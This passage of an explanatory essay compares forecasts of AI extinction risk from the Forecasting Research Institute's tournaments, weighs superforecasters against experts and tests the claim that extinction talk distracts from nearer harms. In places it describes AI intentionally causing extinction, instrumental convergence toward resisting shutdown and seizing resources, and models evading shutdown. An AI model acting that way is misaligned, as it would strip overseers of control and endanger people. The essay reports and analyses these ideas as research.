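| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

The median concerned participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450. Sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that only people could do, similar to the new occupations that David Autor says kept people employed. They also expected AI to gain physical skills later than cognitive ones, which is Rodney Brooks's argument about robots.

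The groups disagreed about more than the timing of a catastrophe. They disagreed most about what AI would do of its own accord. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Their estimates for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

The two groups also started from different assumptions about what happens if nobody does anything special. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Five independent events that each have a 50% chance will all happen about 3% of the time, so the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five and about 97% if survival does. Counting the events doesn't determine which list is the right one to make.

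Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One suggested that because nobody has ever built AGI, precedent favours the sceptics and their opponents have to rely on theory. Another thought this was probably right, but said that a long argument that fails to convince people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That is a fair point, but superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. The average question in one large comparison stayed open for 214 days, and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

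Some of the gap may also come from expressing different kinds of uncertainty as a single number. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. People might say one in six if asked how confident they are of rolling a star, but four in six if asked whether a star could come up. Similarly, a forecaster who counts only dangers researchers have demonstrated will give a much lower number than one who counts every danger researchers have not ruled out.

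### How the forecasts have fared

The earlier tournament, held in 2022, had 169 participants. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its short-term questions were known. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, compared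 with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

This counts against the sceptics' sense of timing, and Brooks made a similar mistake about deep learning. It is weaker evidence against their forecasts of extinction, because those depended heavily on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how society would respond, which exam scores do not measure.

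### Experts and outsiders

A person's field seems somewhat related to their views on AI risk. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for other extinction risks, such as nuclear war, but the gap was much larger for AI. Specialists may know more about the danger, but they may also have chosen their specialty because they were already worried.

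Even specialists vary in how well they know the arguments. Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that takes over Earth's resources to help it solve the Riemann hypothesis. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the arguments persuade people who hear them, or because unworried people don't look them up. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent weeks studying the arguments and barely changed their views, which suggests that explaining the arguments better would not persuade everyone.

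These figures do not separate economists from computer scientists. At MIT, the roboticist who spent decades building intelligent machines is far less worried than the cosmologist. This is the reverse of the tournament's pattern, but two people are too few to generalize from.

### Testing the distraction claim

Acemoglu thinks talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms. Tegmark, by contrast, told the Guardian in May 2024 that big technology companies had distracted the world from existential risk.

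Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested Acemoglu's version of the distraction argument on the public. In three online experiments, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits, and asked how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

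The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post by Hoes that says the experiments had 10,800 participants. The blog post concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

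Her wording fits the evidence better. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about jobs. But survey respondents can say they are worried about both without having to choose between them. Legislators have limited time, and a foundation that spends $10 million on preventing extinction cannot spend the same money on retraining workers. Participants also read only a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. Researchers could count hearings and grants before and after the 2023 warnings, but ChatGPT's release a few months earlier would have changed those numbers anyway.

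Warnings about extinction might also fail to motivate people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper is a preprint, and its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, but the result fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about people's priorities. If it is right, Tegmark may win more support by talking about his son's economic future than by talking about killer machines.

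### The four professors and the five questions

The table shows where Tegmark, Brooks, Acemoglu and Autor stand. "None found" means that no clear public statement turned up, though the person may still have an opinion.

| | Tegmark | Brooks | Acemoglu | Autor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build superintelligence, and when? | Yes, perhaps soon | Possible, but far off | Not close, but not ruled out | None found |
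| Could people control it? | Probably not after a race | Yes, by learning from weaker machines | Today's models, if better trained | None found |
| Which harms come first? | Extinction matters most | None found | Lost jobs and weaker democracy | Expertise losing its value |
| Does one harm distract from another? | Companies distract from extinction | None found | Extinction distracts from present harms | None found |
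| Who should decide? | Regulators, scientists and the public | None found | Democratic institutions | Companies, steered by public policy |

None of the four seems to have published answers to FRI's questions, but their arguments suggest which ones might move them.

Tegmark's remedies are close to the events that would have most reassured the concerned group. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the group's median forecast would fall to 2%. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower it to 9%, partly because a world that could agree on a pause would probably handle AI better in other ways. The group gave each event only a 5% chance.

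Brooks is calm about AI partly because he expects people to learn from the failures of weaker machines. That expectation would be wrong if AI killed a large number of people and then, in a second event, killed even more. The median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance by 2030 and would raise the forecast of catastrophe from 0.12% to 1.3% if it happened. A robot that could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions would be a weaker test of Brooks's reasons for calm. It would count against his predictions about robot hands, but it would raise the median sceptic's forecast only to 0.20%.

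Acemoglu might change his mind about control if METR found that models could evade shutdown even after companies had improved their training and monitoring. The FRI study mostly doesn't cover his main fear, which is that companies will use obedient AI systems to gain power. It asked instead whether an AI system would swing an election autonomously and intentionally. The closest question to his fear was whether human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 4% chance and the median concerned participant 2%, so a person's view of extinction was a poor guide to their view of this danger.

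Autor has not published a forecast of catastrophe that the answer to a crux could change. He would learn more from whether the sceptics are right that a long tail of tasks will still need people once AI can do 95% of cognitive work, because his hopes for wages depend on people still having something scarce to sell.

Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would have changed their views most if superforecasters became worried, and the concerned group if leading alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would not have changed their view at all in response to the alignment researchers. If Brooks is similar, one roboticist becoming worried would do more to change his mind than another letter from Tegmark.
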